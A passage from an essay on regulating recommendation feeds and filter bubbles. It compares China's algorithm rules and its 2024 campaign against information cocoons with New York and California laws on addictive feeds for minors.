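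Trattner also suggests a useful test for enforcement. An auditor could exclude a subject and check whether it reappears before the exclusion ends, or click "show less" and compare the subject's frequency with a suitable baseline. This would establish whether the control works as described. Separate evidence would be needed to show whether it reduces polarisation or improves mental health.

### China and the United States

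China comes closest to treating narrowed exposure as a harm in itself. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require services to let people turn off personalised recommendations and choose or delete the labels used to profile them. The rules also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and encourage platforms to break up runs of similar content. In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies began a campaign whose targets included information cocoons. They told platforms to vary their recommendations and not to hook people with highly similar content.

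This addresses the filter bubble directly, without waiting for evidence of damage to elections or mental health. It also shows why critics worry about who defines variety. The 2022 rules direct platforms to display content that fits "mainstream values" prominently, so a feed could cover many subjects but offer only approved opinions on some of them. Such a feed would satisfy a measure of variety based on categories, but people still wouldn't see the arguments that Nguyen thinks they need. It would be close to the government filter that Milano and colleagues warned about.

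In the United States, New York and California passed laws in 2024 to stop platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both laws define such a feed mainly by its use of information about the user or their device to select content, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. Because the definition does not depend on how hard the feed is to leave, a varied, restful feed built from a teenager's viewing history could count as addictive, while an endless list of the most popular videos, the same for everyone, might not. The laws aim to reduce compulsive use, but they do so by restricting personalisation, so they may do more to limit filter bubbles than their titles suggest.

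American platforms can also argue that ranking is speech protected by the First Amendment. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's law before trial, although it blocked a rule about displaying like counts. A law that required feeds to be diverse might be harder to defend, because a court could see it as the state telling platforms what to say.

None of these laws treats boredom as a harm in itself. China's campaign restricts repetitive content because it may be addictive or narrow people's horizons, not because it is dull. That seems reasonable, since boredom fades with rest, people usually notice it, and they can often leave, which costs the platform money. Legal protection is easier to justify for someone who can't easily leave, such as an older person who relies on a single companion robot, but even then a control that reliably paused an activity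 might be enough.
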